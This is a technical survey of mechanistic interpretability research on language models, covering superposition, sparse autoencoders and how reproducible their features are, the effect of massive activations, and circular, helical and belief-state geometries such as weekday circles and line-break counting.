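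The requirement for use is looser than the one Park and colleagues set, because it does not require other concepts to stay the same. An intervention that changed the answer but garbled everything else could satisfy it. A claim about one dataset also may not hold for another, so a truth probe's success on short factual statements does not show that it can detect lies in conversation.

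## More concepts than dimensions

A model can store more concepts than its activations have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. If every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a model with 4,096-dimensional activations could represent at most 4,096 concepts, which seems far too few for a system that can discuss individual towns, proteins and film characters. But a model can tell directions apart even if they are only nearly perpendicular, and a high-dimensional space has room for vastly more directions of that kind.

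### What interference costs

Suppose feature $i$ has the unit direction $w_i$ and the strength $f_i$, and the activation is the sum $x=\sum_j f_j w_j$. Reading along $w_i$ gives

$$x\cdot w_i = f_i + \sum_{j\ne i} f_j\,(w_j\cdot w_i).$$

The second term is interference from the other features. If $K$ of them are active at strength 1 and the directions are random, it has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{K/d}$. In 4,096 dimensions with 50 active features, that is 0.11, compared with a signal of 1. A threshold of 0.5 would be 4.5 standard deviations above zero, so we'd expect fewer than one false positive among 100,000 inactive features. If all 100,000 were active at once, the standard deviation would be 4.9 and the signal would be lost.

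The number of features active at once matters much more than the number stored. Superposition is plausible in language models because any one token involves only a few of the concepts a model represents. Garg and colleagues proved that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear probe must be able to read each one.

### Five features in two dimensions

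Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce superposition. Their toy model squeezes $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers, with $m<n$, and then tries to recover them:

$$x = Wf,\qquad \hat f=\text{ReLU}(W^\top x+b),\qquad L=\sum_i I_i\,(f_i-\hat f_i)^2.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Without the ReLU, the best solution keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, much as PCA would. With the ReLU, the trained model does the same when features are usually active, but it starts to store more than $m$ features as they become active less often.

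When a model has two dimensions for five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the columns of $W$ form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring columns are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and non-neighbouring columns are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. The table shows the output when the columns of $W$ have length 1 and $b=0$. The table's last column gives the average error of a model that instead gives two features a dimension each and ignores the other three.

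| Features active at strength 1 | Output of the pentagon | Squared error | Error with two dedicated dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31) | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 2 | (1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0) | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0) | 1.69 | 1.2 |
| All five | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 3 |

When features 1 and 3 are active together, feature 2 has the strongest output even though it is inactive. When all five are active, their vectors cancel. But if each is active 5% of the time, 90% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, and the pentagon does much better on these. The ReLU removes all the negative interference. Trained models also learn a slightly negative $b$, which removes some of the positive interference, and they lengthen their vectors to compensate.

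Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets by

$$\frac{W_i\cdot W_i}{\sum_j (u_i\cdot W_j)^2},\qquad u_i=\frac{W_i}{\|W_i\|}.$$

Here $W_i$ is column $i$ of $W$. For the pentagon, the result is $1/(1+2\times0.31^2+2\times0.81^2)=2/5$. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions such as 1/2, where two features point in opposite directions, and 2/3, where three form a triangle. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such neat shapes are partly specific to the toy model. The shapes also depend on the features being alike. When one of the pentagon's five features is rare enough, the model drops it and arranges the other four as two opposite pairs.

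Networks can also compute with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs, and when the inputs were sparse, it computed more absolute values than it had neurons. In such networks, interference affects the weights as well as the activations. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model. The evidence that large language models use superposition is less direct, since nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

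### How a sparse autoencoder works

PCA can't undo superposition, because it finds at most as many directions as there are dimensions and makes them all perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation using only a few of them. The SAEs that Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained on GPT-2 have 16,384 directions for 768-dimensional activations, and use 64 at a time. They compute

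$$z=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i z_i d_i.$$

The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each of 16,384 vectors and adds a bias to each result. The ReLU sets negative results to zero, and the TopK rule keeps the 64 largest and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number $z_i$ by a dictionary vector $d_i$ of length 1 and adds up the results. Training adjusts both sets of vectors to reduce the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$, in this case over a billion activations, without labels.

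Other SAEs enforce sparsity differently. Instead of a TopK step, the original kind adds a penalty $\alpha\sum_i z_i$ to the loss, which pushes small strengths to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature.

An SAE feature consists of an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. After training, researchers interpret the feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, or by asking a language model to write a description and testing whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new texts. Neither method shows whether the feature matches anything the original model uses.

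The method assumes that every activation is approximately a sum of a few dictionary vectors with non-negative strengths. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes each feature on its own as tracing a ray, and several active features together as spanning a cone. Because strengths can't be negative, opposites such as hot and cold need two features. A concept that lies on a curve, such as the days of the week, doesn't fit on one ray, so the SAE has to cover it with several features.

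*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) works out what follows if the assumption holds exactly. Suppose that every activation is a non-negative sum of at most $K$ of $M$ "atomic" directions, that different sparse combinations give clearly different activations, and that the data cover the possible combinations richly enough. Then no other dictionary of the same size can describe every activation exactly with $K$ directions at a time. A smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$ directions for some activations. If language models met these conditions and training worked perfectly, two SAEs of the right size would find the same features.

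### Features that change with the random seed

In practice, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data often learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one feed-forward layer of the small model Pythia 160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

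Only 42% of the features passed. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained from nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features had clear descriptions that predicted their activity well, so any single SAE probably misses features that people could interpret. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

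The cosine threshold of 0.7 is strict. In 768 dimensions, it is 19 standard deviations above the mean for random directions. A pair with a cosine of 0.5 fails, even though two random vectors would almost never be that close. A feature counted as missing from the other dictionary may therefore still have similar features there.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features in a given SAE were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing a random set of them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The automatic descriptions of unstable features were also more often about spelling, with 39% containing the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable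 features.

The individual unstable features changed from seed to seed, but they occupied much the same region. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their decoder vectors worked almost equally well on another SAE. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also fitted the other SAEs' unstable features well, but this is weaker evidence, because the unstable features effectively spread over 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, and any two subspaces that large overlap heavily.

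Gerasimov and colleagues propose that the true features in such a region are crowded into too few dimensions for an SAE to separate them. If many features lie in one plane, for example, an SAE can describe points in that plane using many sets of directions, and the seed determines which set it learns. They tested this on artificial data with 80 features in general position and 20 in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The experiment shows that crowding can cause instability, but not that it is the main cause in GPT-2. Bhalla and colleagues offer a related explanation, that an SAE can divide a curved concept among its features in several equally good ways.

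The type of SAE also affects stability. Gerasimov and colleagues report the following results for the same GPT-2 layer. Variance explained is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations.

| Sparsity rule | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
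| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Stability is also a useful check on automatic descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, many features still got descriptions that scored well, but few of those features reappeared with other seeds.

### How much of a dictionary is reproducible

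Some researchers think the pessimism is overdone. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, matched the features of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 160M with different seeds and found an average cosine of 0.80. The average rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. They had picked the SAE settings that gave the highest agreement, and about one pair in six still had a cosine below 0.58. They also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, report the opposite, so the ranking of SAE types seems to depend on the settings and the measure.

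Song and colleagues also argue from theory that TopK SAEs should agree. They use a theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary if reconstruction is perfect, different sparse combinations never produce the same activation, and the data include a suitable set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ the number active at once. In a toy problem with $n=16$ and $k=3$, the theorem requires 940,800 examples, but TopK SAEs recovered the true features well from only 50,000, so the condition is stricter than necessary, at least in that problem. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the theorem requires more than $10^{360}$ examples, so it gives no guarantee for any SAE of that size that one could train.

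The theory of Peng and colleagues makes more realistic predictions. It allows for a dictionary too small to include every atomic feature, and predicts that such a dictionary should still find the most common ones, while larger dictionaries should find those and rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger SAEs, at a cosine threshold of 0.7. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26–59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% of PCA directions.

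They also respond to the common complaint that a broad feature in a small SAE "splits" into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. In one of their tests, a feature for words beginning with "a" got worse as the SAEs grew, then recovered in the largest ones. This decline disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more features at once, which suggests that limiting active features too tightly causes much of the splitting.

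These results are good evidence that SAEs repeatedly find a common core of frequent features. They are weaker evidence that activations consist entirely of atomic features, because the core could equally well coexist with crowded or curved regions that have no unique decomposition. Results from embedding models may also not hold for the middle layers of a language model.

Some of the disagreement between SAEs comes from training them on too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of TopK SAE, 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, even though reconstruction was already near the reference level. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features are reproducible. More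 data doesn't remove all the instability either. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Distortion by very large activations

Many transformers produce enormous values, known as massive activations, in a few dimensions and at a few token positions, often the first. Attention heads direct attention to these positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lay along the first principal component, and traced this to massive activations.

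This makes variance explained misleading. If the first component accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest}\approx\frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1-w_1}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. Among published SAEs, the unexplained share outside the first component was about twice the overall unexplained share for Gemma Scope 2, but nearly equal to it for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. Normalising activations before training, as OpenAI did, largely avoids the problem.

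Massive activations also make some features unstable. Suppose the SAE has to reconstruct $(12, 0)$, where the first axis is the dominant component. It can use one feature with direction $(1, 0)$ at strength 12, or two with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ at strength 10 each. Both reconstructions are exact, so the TopK loss is the same for both if they fit within the limit on active features. In the second case, deleting the first feature leaves $(6, -8)$, which has a large error along the second axis. The deleted feature then looks important, although along that axis it was only cancelling the other feature.

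Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's SAE features by how much deleting each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. This is consistent with the finding that stable features matter more in general, because the features that jointly reconstruct the dominant component make up only about 1% of the dictionary. But researchers often pick features from the top of such rankings. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on total strength, which favours the single feature in the example (12 against 20), the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 6% to 95%.

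They also tried removing the first component before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the error in reconstructing the remaining components fell. But across whole dictionaries the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain little of the seed dependence that Paulo and Belrose found.

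## Concepts as circles, curves and surfaces

Several models represent the days of the week in a circle, which fits badly with the idea that each concept is one direction. A line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days furthest apart, although Monday follows Sunday. Researchers have found helices, twisting curves and triangles for other concepts. Such a shape may show up only in a projection that someone has chosen, so testing it with interventions matters as much as it does for directions.

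### Features that need more than one dimension

Any two numbers can be plotted in a plane, so a two-dimensional plot is no evidence of a two-dimensional concept. Latitude and longitude, for instance, may simply be two concepts that often occur together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, offer a definition that excludes such cases. They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector $f$ to every input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its space so that the coordinates split into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of two conditions:

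- The feature is separable: $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$, so knowing $a$ gives no information about $b$. Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- The feature is a mixture: for some share of the inputs $b$ is exactly zero, and those inputs occupy a lower-dimensional space of their own. Dog breeds with one axis each are an example, since a poodle has a zero on every other breed's axis.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

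A circle passes both tests. Let $x=\cos\theta$ and $y=\sin\theta$, with every angle equally likely. Then $x$ and $y$ are uncorrelated but not independent, because $x=1$ forces $y$ to be 0 and $x=0$ forces $y$ to be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes doesn't make the coordinates independent, since the distribution is the same after any rotation. No line contains a substantial part of the circle, either.

Real activations never meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come:

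$$S(f)=\min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b),\qquad M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\ P\Big(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\Big).$$

Here $I(a;b)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that one group of coordinates provides about the other. For seven evenly spaced points, $S$ is about 1.95 bits, out of the 2.81 bits needed to identify a day. The second index finds the line with the largest share of the activations near it. Seven isolated points do worse on this test, because a line through any two of them contains 29% of the data. They would count as a mixture under the strict definition, so the classification depends on whether any activations lie between the points for the days.

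### Weekday and month circles

The SAE features that cover a circle have similar directions, so Engels and colleagues grouped features by cosine similarity. They then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and scored the results with the two indices. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively. The circles appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Weekdays and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

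A circle offers a simple way to do calendar arithmetic. Each day takes up $360/7\approx51.4$ degrees, so adding days means rotating:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos(\alpha+\beta)\\ \sin(\alpha+\beta)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\beta&-\sin\beta\\ \sin\beta&\cos\beta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha\\ \sin\alpha\end{pmatrix}.$$

If Monday is at 0 degrees, moving four days ahead is a turn of about 206 degrees, to Friday. Another four days bring the total to about 411 degrees, the same position as 51, which is Tuesday, so the week wraps around without any extra rule. A transformer can easily rotate by a fixed angle, because that only takes a fixed matrix. But when the number of days comes from the text, the model has to multiply the coordinates of $\alpha$ by those of $\beta$, which requires a nonlinear step.

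Engels and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, although it has circular representations of both weekdays and months, so having such a representation doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.

To test whether the two larger models use the circle, the researchers fitted a linear map from the top five principal components at the day's token to a circle. They then replaced one day's position on the circle with another's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. They also moved Mistral's activation to points all over the plane, and the answers suggested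 that the angle determines which day the model uses. A position in two dimensions is therefore enough to specify the day for these models, but the experiment doesn't show that they add days by rotating.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found several circles at once in the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

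$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^\top,\qquad T=2,5,10,100.$$

The matrix $C$, which they fitted by regression, places these nine values in activation space. With a single period the formula describes an ordinary helix, which circles around while it moves steadily forward. With four periods, adding two numbers means adding four pairs of angles, as for 27 + 35:

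| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 35 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The sum is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Remainder 2 after division by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | The last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | The last two digits are 62 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough by itself if activations had no noise. But 62 and 63 are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, compared with 36 degrees on the circle with period 10 and 180 degrees on the one with period 2.

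Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix causally by running a model on a sum, replacing the activation of the first number with the fitted helix value of a different number, and measuring how much the score of the new correct answer rose. In GPT-J, it rose by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the new number's complete activation, 6.13 for its first nine principal components and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. The helix doesn't capture everything about numbers, since for multiplication by 1.5 it raised the score by 5.16, while the principal components raised it by 6.65.

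In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the two helices to the last token. The feed-forward networks in layers 14–18 then build a helix for the sum, and later feed-forward networks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the networks combine the two helices. The sum's helix had a weaker causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models.

### Months added as ordinary numbers

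Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same machinery as for ordinary sums, and later converting 14 to February. It does not rotate around the circle of months, as one might expect.

They first searched for small subspaces whose contents they could swap between two prompts with a predictable effect. For example, moving the offset from one months question to another should change the answer to match. At the last token, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before layer 18's feed-forward network. Just after it, swapping the input month worked about 80 percentage points less often, and the answer could now be swapped. But a probe couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22–25, so the model seems to combine the inputs without using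 that circle.

Swaps between tasks gave more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama answered "February". When they copied it from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, Llama output 14 or, unexpectedly, 114. Llama produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases if answers with extra hundreds are counted as correct. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different outputs, though both correspond to September. Even for months questions that Llama got wrong, 63% of the swaps produced the right sum, so the error often came from converting the sum back to a month.

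Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons of layer 18, about 0.2% of that feed-forward network's neurons. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24% when these neurons were set to zero, but only to 86% when all the network's other neurons were. The neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Llama's feed-forward networks also multiply two linear readings of the activation, which gives the product needed for a rotation. In one neuron, the first reading responds to hours that are multiples of five and the second to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five.

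Feucht and colleagues also steered the answers to calendar questions with probes trained only on ordinary sums. This worked, but they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, so other parts of the activation probably carry the sum too.

These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who intervened on the day's own token in early layers. The model can read the day from the weekday circle and then do the arithmetic on number circles. The evidence comes from one model and only from addition questions, and other models may rotate the weekday circle directly.

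### Seven days with nothing between them

If the weekday circle is a continuous ring, a time late on Monday could lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral's activations for "very late on Monday" do move towards Tuesday, and those for "very early" towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but concluded that the shifts don't represent time. The largest shift for a clock time was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44–60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane.

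They also intervened on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation along the ring, halfway towards the next or previous day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same length outside the ring's plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

When a sentence was uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near one day's angle rather than filling the gap between the two, and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together and rarely rotated them. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation around the ring at layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days.

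They therefore describe the weekdays as seven spokes. The experiments on time are the most convincing evidence, because they test a specific intermediate meaning and find no effect. The uneven response of the output is weaker evidence, since part of it comes from the scores of the weekday names themselves. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not hold for continuous quantities.

### Comparing candidate shapes

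A researcher who expects a circle may find one even if another shape fits better. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, propose a method, SMDS, that compares several shapes on the same scale. Each candidate is a rule for how far apart two labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ should be. SMDS then looks for a linear projection $W$ of the activations that reproduces those distances:

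$$L=\sum_{i<j}\Big(\|W(x_i-x_j)\|^2-d(y_i,y_j)^2\Big)^2.$$

For dates, the labels run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. With $\delta=|y_i-y_j|$, four of the candidates predict the following distances:

| Shape | $d(y_i,y_j)$ | 1 January to 1 July | 1 January to 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | $\delta$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Semicircle | $2\sin(\pi\delta/2)$ | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | $2\sin(\pi\min(\delta,1-\delta))$ | 2 | 0 |
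| Clusters | 1 if the labels differ | 1 | 1 |

The method ranks the shapes by how well the distances match on activations not used to fit $W$. On small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, a circle fitted dates best when the prompt asked who did something first. When a question about seasons followed the same text, clusters fitted best, so the arrangement depends on the task. Different shapes often score similarly, and Tiblias and colleagues use repeated statistical tests to separate them.

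A good fit may also come from the linear projection rather than from the model's own geometry. If a model represented the seven days by seven perpendicular vectors, with no circular order, a linear map could still send them to the corners of a heptagon, and new sentences about the same days would land there too. A stricter test would leave some days out when fitting the projection and then check where they land. Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the subspaces that SMDS found, which harmed the models' answers, while similar noise in random subspaces made almost no difference. This shows that the models use those subspaces, but not that they use a circle, since noise would also disrupt a line or a set of clusters.

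### Counting characters to break a line

The most complete account of a model calculating with a curve is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when a line will end in text with a fixed line width. The model's input consists of tokens, so it must keep count of the characters in them. The researchers wrapped the text at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

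Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions are needed to capture 95% of their variance. The count is therefore not a single direction, even though a linear probe can predict it almost perfectly ($R^2=0.985$). Ten sparse features also cover the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two overlap at any given point.

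Removing the six-dimensional subspace made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In a finer test, the researchers used a prompt in which "aluminum" would not fit on a line that already had 42 characters. Within the six dimensions, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count, which was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

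To find the end of the line, the model has to compare the current count $i$ with the line width $k$, which it represents on a similar curve at earlier line breaks. Some attention heads make this comparison through their query and key vectors. A simplified version with circles shows how. Place the count at angle $i\varphi$ and the width at angle $k\varphi$, and let the head rotate the count by a further $\epsilon\varphi$. The dot product of the two unit vectors is then

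$$\cos\big((i+\epsilon-k)\varphi\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain. If each quantity were a single number, the head could only compute a multiple of $ik$, which grows steadily and has no peak near the end of the line.

The weights of the real heads match this account. In the residual stream, the probe vectors for count and width have cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. After one head applies its query and key matrices, the best-aligned pairs have a cosine similarity of almost 1, and in these pairs the count is slightly smaller than the width. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but other heads use different offsets, and together the heads' outputs separate all the relevant distances.

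Later in the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The model can therefore use a flat boundary to separate activations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary fitted to average activations separated line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

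Curvature also helps the model distinguish neighbouring counts. If 150 counts were evenly spaced along a straight line, either they would be very close together or the line would have to be very long. A longer line doesn't help much, because normalisation rescales the vectors, and those for distant counts point in nearly the same direction. A curve can keep all the vectors at a similar length and still separate them.

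### Beliefs about a hidden state

Theory can sometimes predict a shape before anyone looks at the activations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a process has a few hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities. A good predictor can't see the state, so it has to maintain a belief, a probability for each possible state, and update it after every token $x$:

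$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}.$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from one given state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One example is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit (0 or 1). At first, all three positions in the cycle are equally likely, so the predictor's belief is $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$. Suppose the first digit is 1. It was either the fixed 1, with weight 1/3, or a random digit that happened to be 1, with weight 1/6. The chance that a random digit comes next is therefore 2/3, and the chance that the fixed 0 comes next is 1/3. If the second digit is also 1, it must have been the random one, so the predictor now knows its place in the cycle.

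With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs that can occur form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream to the triangle, and the same fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre.

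An experiment with a second process tested whether the activations encoded only next-token probabilities. The process suits this test because some beliefs about it give the same next-token prediction but different predictions further ahead. Distances between the represented beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$). The match required activations from all layers together.

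All of this evidence comes from reading activations. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the transformer updates its beliefs by the rule above, and their processes had at most five hidden states. But their evidence is stronger than that from an ordinary projection, because the theory specified an intricate shape in advance.

A model that tracked every combination of states in a realistic world would need far too many dimensions for its beliefs. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five three-state processes into one stream of tokens, with each token standing for a combination of five hidden symbols. A belief over all $3^5$ combinations varies in 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent once the tokens are known, five separate beliefs contain the same information and need only $5\times2=10$.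 During training, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell to about 10, whereas the full belief would have needed 135 to hold the same share. The separate beliefs occupied perpendicular subspaces.

When the researchers made the processes depend on each other, keeping a separate belief about each one lost some information. The transformers still learned separate beliefs first, then gradually added dimensions to recover the missing information. Larger transformers with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results, so a lack of space doesn't explain why separate beliefs came first. The evidence again covers only how the activations are arranged, because the researchers did not intervene on them to test how the model uses that arrangement.

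### Layouts learned from a prompt

A model can also acquire a new arrangement of concepts from its context. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) assigned ordinary words to the points of a square grid, a hexagonal grid or a ring, without regard to their meanings. It then gave Llama 3.1 8B long sequences of these words, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. After enough steps, the words' activations reflected the layout, with neighbouring words close together.

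*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) measured the effect in two ways. Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between the activations of words that are neighbours in the layout, so it falls as neighbours move together. It would also fall if all the words collapsed to one point, so the paper checked whether distances between activations correlate with distances in the layout. Both measures improved as the prompt grew, though for some models and layouts the structure appeared early and later degraded. But the models often couldn't use the layout flexibly, even when it was clearly visible in their activations, so these layouts have the weakest link to behaviour of the shapes in this section.

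### Lines, small subspaces and the linear hypothesis

Engels and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that every concept lies along a line, and that an activation is a sparse sum of such concepts. They reject the first claim and extend the second, replacing each direction with a small subspace:

$$x=\sum_i V_i f_i.$$

The columns of $V_i$ span the subspace of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is now a vector with a few components instead of a single number. A weekday circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane, but a single direction and a strength can't describe it.

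The circle therefore contradicts only some versions of the hypothesis. No single direction represents "one day later", because the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday point in directions 51.4 degrees apart, and the seven steps around the circle add up to zero. This violates the requirement that all pairs of words for a concept differ along the same line. However, a linear probe can still recognise each day, and adding the difference between two days' average activations can turn one day into the other.

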